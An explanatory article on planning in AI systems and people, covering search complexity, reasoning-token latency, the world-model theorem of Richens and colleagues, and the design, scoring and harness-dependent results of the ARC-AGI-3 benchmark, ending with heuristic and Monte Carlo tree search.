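# Strategic planning and decision speed in AI systems and in people

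## What planning is and how its speed is measured

Planning means choosing actions by working out what they will lead to several steps later. People plan journeys, chess moves and building work, and computer programs plan the actions of robots and unmanned vehicles. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote STRIPS, an early artificial intelligence program for planning. It took a description of the starting situation, a description of the desired one, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it causes. It then produced a series of steps leading from the start to the goal. Most of the formal languages researchers now use to describe planning problems descend from the one Fikes and Nilsson devised.

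STRIPS required a person to specify in advance what every action does. Many newer systems have to act in situations that nobody has described for them, and some of those situations change while the system computes. Researchers now also have to work out how a planner can learn what its actions do and how long it can spend computing.

### State, action, goal and plan

Suppose a van driver has four parcels left at eleven in the morning. Three are for nearby addresses on the west side of a river. The fourth is for a pharmacy on the east side that closes at noon. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, including where the van is, which parcels are still aboard, what time it is, and which roads are open. An *action* is anything the driver can do to change the state, such as driving to an address or handing over a parcel. The *goal* is a condition that a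 state either meets or fails to meet. In this example, the goal is for all four customers to have their parcels, with the pharmacy's delivered before noon. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, meant to lead from the present state to the goal. The driver's plan is to cross the bridge, deliver the pharmacy's parcel, and come back to deliver the other three.

These ideas can be written in compact notation. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment by a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T. If the agent (whoever or whatever chooses the actions) takes action a in state s, the next state is T(s, a). *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a test G, where G(s) = 1 if s meets the goal. A plan is then a list of actions that, passed through T one after another, ends in a state where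 G equals 1. The planner cannot test the list on the world without acting, so it needs a world model, meaning whatever lets it predict what its actions will do.

Now the driver reaches the bridge and finds it closed. It was closed before the driver saw the barrier, so the driver's idea of the state was already wrong. Zeng and colleagues allow for this in their notation by giving the agent an observation at each step, which may reveal only part of the state. The old plan now fails at its first action, and the detour over the next bridge takes 25 minutes each way.

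### Reacting and deliberating

An experienced driver may have a habit of delivering the nearest parcel next when a road is blocked. This takes no thought and usually works well, but here it makes the van too late for the pharmacy. The three western deliveries take 50 minutes and the detour another 25, so the van arrives at 12:15. A driver who compares both options sees that taking the detour first gets the van to the pharmacy at 11:25 and back to the west side at 11:50, with the last parcel delivered by 12:40. The right first move is therefore to drive away from three nearby customers, even though nothing visible at the barrier suggests doing so.

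Reacting means giving a learned response to what one sees, while deliberating means predicting several possible futures and comparing them. People often do both at the same time. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the example of a first drive on a highway, where the driver needs quick reactions to stay safe and forethought to reach an exit three lanes away. With practice, people can react to situations that once required deliberation, so a driver who has met the same closed bridge twenty times no longer needs to compare routes.

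Planning becomes strategic when the goal is distant, the outcome of actions is uncertain, and other agents respond to what the planner does. For example, a driver turned away from one bridge may find the other jammed, especially since every other driver turned away is considering the same detour. The best route for each depends on what the rest choose. Wen and colleagues built three computer games around such difficulties. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of moving traffic and can get stuck halfway. In Snake, the food soon disappears, and a player who always grabs the nearest piece may trap the growing snake. In Overcooked, the player shares a kitchen with a partner that acts independently. The partner follows a script that can change, so the game is a milder test than one with an opponent who studies the player and adapts.

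A planner may also be uncertain about the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of puzzle games in which nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the player has to discover the goal by acting. These games come up again below because the Foundation measured people and AI systems on them in the same units.

### Why nobody can examine every plan

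The driver with four parcels can deliver them in 24 different orders. With twelve parcels, there would be 479 million. This kind of growth is the central difficulty of planning, and it happens because the choices at each step multiply. If b actions are possible in every state, there are b × b sequences of two steps, b × b × b of three, and so on.

In chess, the standard example, a position allows about 35 to 38 legal moves on average, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Branching Factor*. With 35 moves per position, the number of possible sequences grows as follows.

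| Steps ahead | Sequences | Time at a million sequences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 31 minutes |
| 12 | about 3.4 billion billion | about 107,000 years |

Hardware 35 times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. In 1950, Claude Shannon, a founder of computer chess, estimated how long a machine would take to search whole games. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) recounts that he assumed about 30 legal moves in a position, hence roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves by White and Black, and a game of 40 such pairs. That gives 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its opening move.

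Trying every possible sequence of actions is feasible when the sequences are very short. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-3 agents, ran such a search on 19 games that its own agent had failed to solve. With seven actions and at most three steps, there are 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 sequences per game, and at a tenth of a second each, the search covered all 19 games in 13 minutes. At the same pace, sequences of up to ten steps would take just over a year per game, and the human baseline on the public games averages more than 90 actions per level. Counting only seven actions also understates the number of choices, because one of them is a click on any cell of a 64 by 64 grid.

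These counts somewhat overstate the work, because different sequences often lead to the same state and a planner that recognises this can skip the duplicates. But in any problem of realistic size, far too many possibilities remain to examine them all. Every planner, human or machine, leaves most of them unexamined, and planners differ mainly in which ones they skip and how they choose them.

### Language models and reasoning tokens

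Researchers who measure planning in AI systems now work mostly with language models. A language model is a large neural network that predicts how a given text continues. It produces text one *token* at a time, and appends each token to the text before predicting the next. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. To let a language model play a game or operate a computer, engineers surround it with software called a *harness*, which feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out the actions it names.

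A language model that answers at once resembles a reacting driver, at least from the outside. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on hard problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers then began training models to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts earn a reward. A model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers is called a *reasoning model*, and OpenAI's o1 was an early commercial example. The text it writes before answering consists of *reasoning tokens*. The model can deliberate in this text by naming a move, predicting what would follow, finding a fault and trying another move.

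Wen and colleagues calculate a model's response time by multiplying the number of tokens it writes by the time per token. At 50 tokens a second, for example, 8,000 reasoning tokens take 160 seconds. Each of their three games advances after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished. They compared a reactive agent, which used a model without long reasoning (DeepSeek's V3), with a planning agent, which used DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games went from easy to hard. The planning agent scored 0.92 when it had 32,000 tokens between game steps. With 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.05 because the game had moved on by the time it had a plan.

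V3 and R1 are old models, and their scores tell us little about current ones, but the trade-off still appears in newer work. In November 2026 Schneider and colleagues trained several versions of one small model on Frogger and Snake. The version that reasoned, but had trained in games that paused while it reasoned, lost at least 97% of its reward at the fastest setting. The version that only reacted was unaffected by speed but scored poorly throughout. It also lost 28% of its average reward on tasks absent from its training, while no reasoning version lost more than 10%. This loss on new tasks matters more for a planner that must handle unfamiliar situations, because a learned response works well only when the new case resembles the old ones.

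The number of output tokens is a fair measure of planning time for a model that reads little and reasons at length, but a poor one for agents that operate desktop software. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two such agents and found that reading, rather than writing, took up most of the time in the planning calls. Each request to the model included the history and screenshots from all earlier steps, so late steps could take about three times as long as early ones.

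### Latency, total time and number of actions

"Fast" can mean at least three things for a planner. *Latency* is the time from an observation to the action taken on it. *Total time* is how long the whole task takes, including all the latencies and the time needed to carry out the actions. The *number of actions* is how many moves the planner makes, however long it thinks between them. A delivery driver who stops for five minutes to study a map has a long latency at that point but may still finish the round half an hour sooner.

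Two agents can take a similar number of steps to finish a task but very different amounts of time. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents creating a computer user account with restricted access. One finished in 50 steps and a little over 40 minutes. The other took 54 steps but almost twice as long, because at every step it generated several candidate actions and then called another model to choose between them. In another task, an agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate would take someone with basic computer experience less than 30 seconds.

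Those models date from 2025. OpenAI reports that in latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of computer tasks, its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are total times, so they don't show how long a user would wait for any single click.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a single measure, *action efficiency*: the number of actions a player uses to reach the goal, compared with a human baseline. It acknowledges that data, time, computation and risk are all resources, but makes what it calls the "opinionated decision" to fold them into this measure. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, its score is the square of h/a, up to a cap, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The measure is workable because the games change only when the player moves. Reasoning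 and the use of software tools do not count as actions, so a system can think for an hour over each move without lowering its score.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes agents that used fewer actions than people but took much longer. In three sets of runs, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 7,758 to 10,111 actions, 41% to 55% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. Each run covered one game, and the median run in the study lasted 4 hours 26 minutes, while the longest lasted more than 53 hours. People who solved a game in the ARC Prize Foundation's tests took a median of 8.1 minutes.

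The ratio of about 33 to 1 is rough, because Rodionov's run times include many runs by older and weaker models, and the human figure covers a larger pool of candidate games than the 25 public ones. Still, the Sol runs would have had to be about thirty times faster than the study's median to match people's speed, which is hard to believe. The action counts are also open to doubt, since Sol came out after the games were public and may have been trained on them. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports similar results for Astra, which scored as high as 99.9% on games withheld from the public and, in one configuration, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

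Elapsed time also depends on much besides the model. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, one of which preserved the model's reasoning between turns. On the games that Astra solved in both, the harness that preserved reasoning was about 3.66 times as fast. The organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 contest cap time separately from the score. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entrants have nine hours on a single graphics processor for the entire set of games. A low action count is evidence only about behaviour. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning, since two players can take equally few steps for quite different reasons.

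An AI system can take longer than people over each action and still spend about the same total time on a task. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms in which players hunt for gems, the agent of Zeng and colleagues, running on Astra, collected 33 gems in 36 hours and 27,819 actions. The top 50 human players averaged 37.2 hours and 65,876 actions, and collected a median of 29 gems. The agent therefore averaged 4.7 seconds per action, compared with 2.0 for the players. Its time was not spread evenly across actions, because its harness carries out a finished plan move by move without calling the language model again, and stops only when something unexpected happens. One such plan, a route across ice, had 38 moves.

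## Learning how an unfamiliar situation works

A plan of 38 moves across ice is worth carrying out only if the planner can predict where each slide will end. Fikes and Nilsson would have written the rules for ice into STRIPS by hand. A planner in a situation nobody has described must learn the rules itself, usually while already working on a task.

### Exploring, predicting and correcting

The public ARC-AGI-3 game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a newcomer sees only a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The newcomer explores by pressing a key and watching which cells change. Every press counts against the score, so the useful presses are those whose result the player cannot yet predict. For example, a player who suspects that red cells are either walls or doors will learn more by stepping into one than by taking another step across empty floor.

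The player infers rules from enough such results. It also has to work out the goal, which can be harder because the game shows no explicit sign of success until a level ends. Once it has some rules and a likely goal, it can predict where possible actions lead, take the best one, and compare each new screen with its prediction.

These steps can be seen in the programs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing tu93 in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. ARC Prize reports that Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then others for the combat rules and the patrols' movements. Another program, sync_state.py, checked its predictions against what appeared on the screen.

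When a prediction fails, the planner may have a wrong rule or a wrong belief about the current state. The van driver who met the closed bridge was right that vans can cross bridges but wrong to think this one was open, so the remedy was to plan again from the true state. If the bridge is open but its barrier stays down until somebody pays, the driver has a wrong rule and must revise every plan that relied on it. A planner that mistakes a wrong rule for a wrong state may keep returning to the barrier without paying, while one that makes the opposite mistake may stop using bridges altogether.

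Researchers use the term "world model" for many things. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) includes predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on the agent's task and what it has seen so far. Zhu describes a policy as predicting the next action from the history, whereas a forward model predicts what will happen next, given that history and an action. Look-ahead needs a forward model, but researchers have long disputed whether an agent needs look-ahead or could act well in a wide range of situations with a policy alone.

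### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must have an internal model of its environment, at least in a simple kind of environment. In that case, the proof contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without any internal representation.

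They describe the environment by P, the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. (The transition function T, introduced earlier, is the special case in which every P is 0 or 1.) They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and that its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

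A goal in their framework is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the goal's *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent need not be perfect. Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal up to depth n,

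chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds.

In this *regret bound*, δ is the permitted failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, an agent must reach a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible agent reaches it 90% of the time. The condition concerns only competence, not how the agent was built or trained or whether it has consistent preferences.

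The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3, and the gate shuts again before the next pull. A questioner who doesn't know this probability gives the agent the goal of having the gate open either at most r times or more than r times in ten pulls. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action, for example by stepping left for "at most" or right for "more". The questioner records the choice and repeats the question with another r.

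With r = 2, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, so a perfect agent steps right. With r = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it steps left. Because the agent switches at r = 3, the questioner estimates the probability as 3 out of 10. The questioner infers this from the agent's choices, without anyone pulling the lever.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits the error. If δ = 0.2, the agent cannot make a mistake in this example. If δ = 0.4, it may already step left at r = 2, because "at most two" has a 38% chance of success and the agent needs only 60% of 62%, or 37%, to stay within the bound. The questioner might then conclude that the gate opens with probability 0.2.

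Asking about more pulls makes the estimate finer, but requires an agent that is competent at deeper goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. A hundredfold increase in depth cuts the bound about tenfold. Even a poor agent reveals a good model if its goals are deep enough. For example, with δ = 0.9, the bound at depth 1,001 is 0.071.

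For rare events, the error allowed by the bound can exceed the probability itself. If P = 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.1 and depth 101 may be off by 0.015, so it could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the bound.

The result also depends on the goals having several steps. Richens and colleagues proved separately that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at reaching states one step away. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. This fits the example of the driver at the bridge, whose nearest-parcel habit was good enough until the deliveries had to be put in order.

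Real agents will usually violate the regret bound, since they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the questioning method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the formula predicts. However, the environment was tiny, so this result doesn't show that the method would work as well on an agent that operates a computer.

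### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions: that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state.

For agents that act at random, the questioner looks at which first step is more probable instead of which one the agent takes. Cifuentes requires δ to be below one half because an agent that tosses a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time, whatever the probability of the gate opening. It therefore always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices contain no information about the gate. When δ is below one half, the choices do provide information, though less precisely than a deterministic agent's. At depth 201, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is 0.079, compared with 0.053 for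 a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also found simpler questions for deterministic agents. The original goals cover a huge number of sequences, because a gate can open three times in ten pulls in many different orders. Cifuentes instead asks the agent to choose between two sequences, such as an opening on the first pull and three failures in a row. If the gate opens with probability 0.3, three failures are the better bet, at 34%. The single opening is a better bet than four failures in a row, which have a 24% chance. Those two answers place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

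The extension to hidden states is odd because the agent only needs to know which alternative to bet on. An agent in complete darkness cannot tell when it is standing at the lever, but if it wanders at random for long enough, it will eventually reach the lever and pull it ten times. The goals in the proof set no deadline, so after the first step random wandering is as good as any other behaviour. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, even a perfect agent would not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, which is a serious restriction here because the planners people care about have limited time.

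### Having a model without looking ahead

Richens and colleagues state that they proved the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In the lever example, an agent could have such a model without planning. Suppose someone writes the eleven questions, from r = 0 to r = 10, on a sheet of paper with the correct step beside each. Anyone who reads the sheet can work out that the gate opens about three times in ten, but an agent that follows it only looks up each answer and never imagines pulling the lever.

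A complete table for every goal would be impractically large, so a general agent must compress its knowledge. It could use a model that it runs forward, or a collection of learned responses that happen to agree with such a model. The theorem covers both. The two would adapt differently if the world changed, for example if somebody oiled the gate. A planner that looks ahead can change one probability and work out new choices from it, while the owner of the sheet has to obtain eleven new answers. Finding evidence of which method neural networks use requires examining the networks themselves.

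The theorem applies only to agents that are already competent in an environment, however long they took to become so. In a new situation, an agent must first collect information, and Richens and colleagues note that the speed at which it can interact with the environment then limits its learning. How much experience a planner needs before its model is good enough must be measured, and ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct attempt to do so.

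### How the ARC Prize Foundation built and scored ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark of 135 games. The Foundation published 25 as a demonstration, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for its contest. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. At each turn, the player sees one or more frames of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can choose from up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell.

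The designers tried to prevent anyone from succeeding by drawing on prior knowledge. The games rely on ideas that young children have, such as solid objects, inside and outside, gravity, and things that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go". The designers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

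The games are also designed to limit wins by luck. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, and random play must not win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. The first level of each game is exempt because it serves as a tutorial. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. A player can therefore learn the goal without instructions by winning by chance and then considering what was different about that screen.

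For the human baseline, the Foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person saw a game only once, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two people had solved completely.

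ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, which is true but easy to misread, because most plays did not end in a full solution. The table of public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) were full solutions. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, while only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

In April 2026 the Foundation adjusted the squared ratio that gives each level its score. It changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median of the players who completed the level, and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15,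 or 25%. The Foundation stops an agent that uses more than five times the baseline on a level, but this has little effect on the score because a level completed at that pace earns only 4%.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the scoring changed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. In an earlier contest on a preview of the games, the winning entry scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. This is about the simplest world model possible, but it scored higher on the preview games than the large language models did on the final ones.

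By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort and in two harnesses. The *standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes the model selects. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

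| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, scores rose sharply as reasoning increased from low effort upwards, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why. One possibility is that a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little reasoning does it in private and then loses it. The run with the most reasoning was the cheapest in both harnesses. A model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, and each turn costs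 money.

In the run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even when they could solve the games. Its staff now describe a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has grasped the mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This suggests that recent models had more difficulty finding the rules than carrying out a plan afterwards.

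Newer models have since closed about half of the remaining gap to 100% in the standard harness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking, with 79% when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it in November and 81.2% in the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports those results, along with scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon of 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. Tufa Labs won the contest, whose entries have to run offline, with 72.56%. The games can no longer separate the best models when they use the Provider Adapter, and the Foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

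### How Astra wrote a game down

In the standard harness, Astra had to rely on its notes for much of its memory. Many of them are in a shorthand it made up during play, and they show what a model of an unfamiliar situation can look like when it is built on the spot.

One set comes from the eighth level of s5i5, in which the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. A note that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" describes the state. L8 is the level, q2 is a rotation position, 8 is a colour number, and the arrow presumably shows which way the mechanism of that colour points. The note then lists the mechanisms' lengths, so "14=1" means the mechanism in colour 14 is one unit long.

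Another note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", lists the cell to click for each action. For example, clicking (39,4) shortens the colour-9 mechanism. A third note gives the plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The order evidently matters, because the colour-8 mechanism grows to three units, then shrinks to one after the colour-10 mechanism retracts to two.

A frame has 4,096 cells, and the notes reduce it to a rotation and a handful of lengths. Astra can therefore predict the plan's result by changing three numbers, whereas a model of the raw screen would have to redraw thousands of cells. But this assumes that nothing else on the screen matters, and if that is wrong, the notes will not show why a prediction failed. In another game, wa30, Astra recorded the turn, the player's position, which way it faced, and that it was carrying nothing. What the player carries is easy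 to miss in a picture, but it can affect what the next action does.

These notes are better evidence of explicit look-ahead than anything in the theorem, because Astra wrote down a state, a set of operations and an ordered plan before it acted. They do not prove that the written plan caused the moves. But little else carried over from one turn to the next, so a model that ignored the notes would have had to work out the plan again.

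### Harnesses and memory

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this gap and a comparison widely shared when Astra came out, between its 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement on Sol.

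The official harness fairly clearly explains the gap. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that leaves room for at most 42 frames. The human baseline on the public games averages more than 90 actions per level, so Sol lost access to the start of a level before a typical person would have finished it.

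When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. ARC Prize's staff had earlier reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, attributed the scores below 1% to recurring reasoning errors. Sol's results don't refute that explanation, but forgetting may cause some of the apparent reasoning errors.

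In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them with the cost. The Provider Adapter is acceptable under this rule. It also seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models with one another. Runs in PRO-LONG measure something different from either, because they let models write and run code, which the human testers could not do.

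The Foundation's evidence against purpose-built harnesses is weaker than it looks. It had researchers at Duke University build a harness after seeing only three of the public games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers saw, so the harness did carry over to an unseen game. bp35 is also hard for people, and 12 of the 14 who tried it failed to beat it.

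### How unfamiliar the games were

A model may also do well because its developers trained it on similar puzzles. The Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the benchmark's private numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Developers could likewise have generated imitation games for ARC-AGI-3 once its format was public.

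The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an outside test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning considers this consistent with training on data from the genre. Nobody has published a similar check on Astra, and its near-perfect scores on withheld games show only that it could do well without having seen those particular games.

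Familiarity with the genre matters less if the genre is broad, because a person who has played many video games also learns a new one quickly. A bigger limitation, which ARC Prize acknowledges, is that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Under deterministic rules, P is always 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) is zero and so is the error in the formula of Richens and colleagues. One observation can then settle what an action does in a given state. Learning takes far more observations when outcomes depend on chance. After 100 pulls of the lever that opens the gate three times in ten, a careful observer's estimate of that probability could easily still be off by 0.09. A player who learned every ARC-AGI-3 game in half as many actions as humans might have no such advantage where the same action can turn out differently each time.

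Mistakes are also easy to reverse in these games. Players can reset a level whenever they like, and some games let them undo a move. Many situations in which people need to plan allow neither, so a planner has to rely on its model before being able to test it.

The score ignores time, but people earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to be quick and none to limit their actions. The public games have a baseline of about 685 actions each, and successful players took a median of 8.1 minutes over the candidate games, which suggests more than one action a second. At that pace they were probably trying things out to see what happened, whereas a model under no time pressure could think before acting. Astra used fewer actions than people did, which is good evidence that it can learn the rules of a new game from little experience, but the gap might have been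 smaller if people had been paid to use as few actions as possible.

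## Searching for a plan and comparing the options

After GPT-6 Astra worked out what the controls in s5i5 did, it still had to find a sequence of clicks that solved the level. No planner can examine every sequence, so it needs a way to choose which ones to try. *Search* means generating possible courses of action, predicting their results and comparing them. Most practical searches depend on a *value estimate*, a quick judgement of how good a state is, made without looking further ahead.

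### Heuristic search

In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides them into the empty square, one at a time, until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and the hardest need 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) uses it to test language models.

A simple way to estimate value is to count how many squares each tile is from its proper place, ignoring any tiles in the way, and add up the counts. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so this total, h, is never more than the number of moves still needed. Researchers call such an estimate a *heuristic*.

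The best-known heuristic search is A*, which Nilsson and two colleagues published in 1968, three years before STRIPS. It keeps a list of every arrangement it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each the score

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves made so far. It always explores the arrangement with the lowest score. Suppose the list contains one arrangement reached in 4 moves with h = 10, and another reached in 7 moves with h = 6. Their scores are 14 and 13, so A* explores the second. If everything that follows from it scores 15 or more, A* returns to the first, which is still on the list. When A* finally takes a finished puzzle off the list, no solution can be shorter, because every alternative still on the list would need at least as many moves.

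This guarantee takes time, since A* has to rule out every shorter solution. Greedy best-first search ignores g and explores whichever arrangement has the lowest h. It usually finds a solution sooner, but the solution may be much longer. Weighted A* is a compromise that multiplies h by a number greater than 1.

A better heuristic reduces the amount of search. For the problems in *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), the perfect heuristic is the number of steps in the shortest plan from each state to the goal. A planner with this heuristic would not need to search, because it could reach the goal by repeatedly taking any action that lowered the number by one.

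In chess, the planner must also assume that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses *alpha-beta search*, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose Stockfish finds that one move secures at least a draw, then finds that the opponent can win after another move. It can reject the second move without examining other replies to it.

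### Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind's AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, but chose them more selectively (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games in a match between them.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It searches by running many simulations, which build a tree of positions. Each simulation starts from the present position and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program includes that value in the average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. The method is called Monte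 Carlo tree search because earlier programs evaluated a position by playing random games from it.

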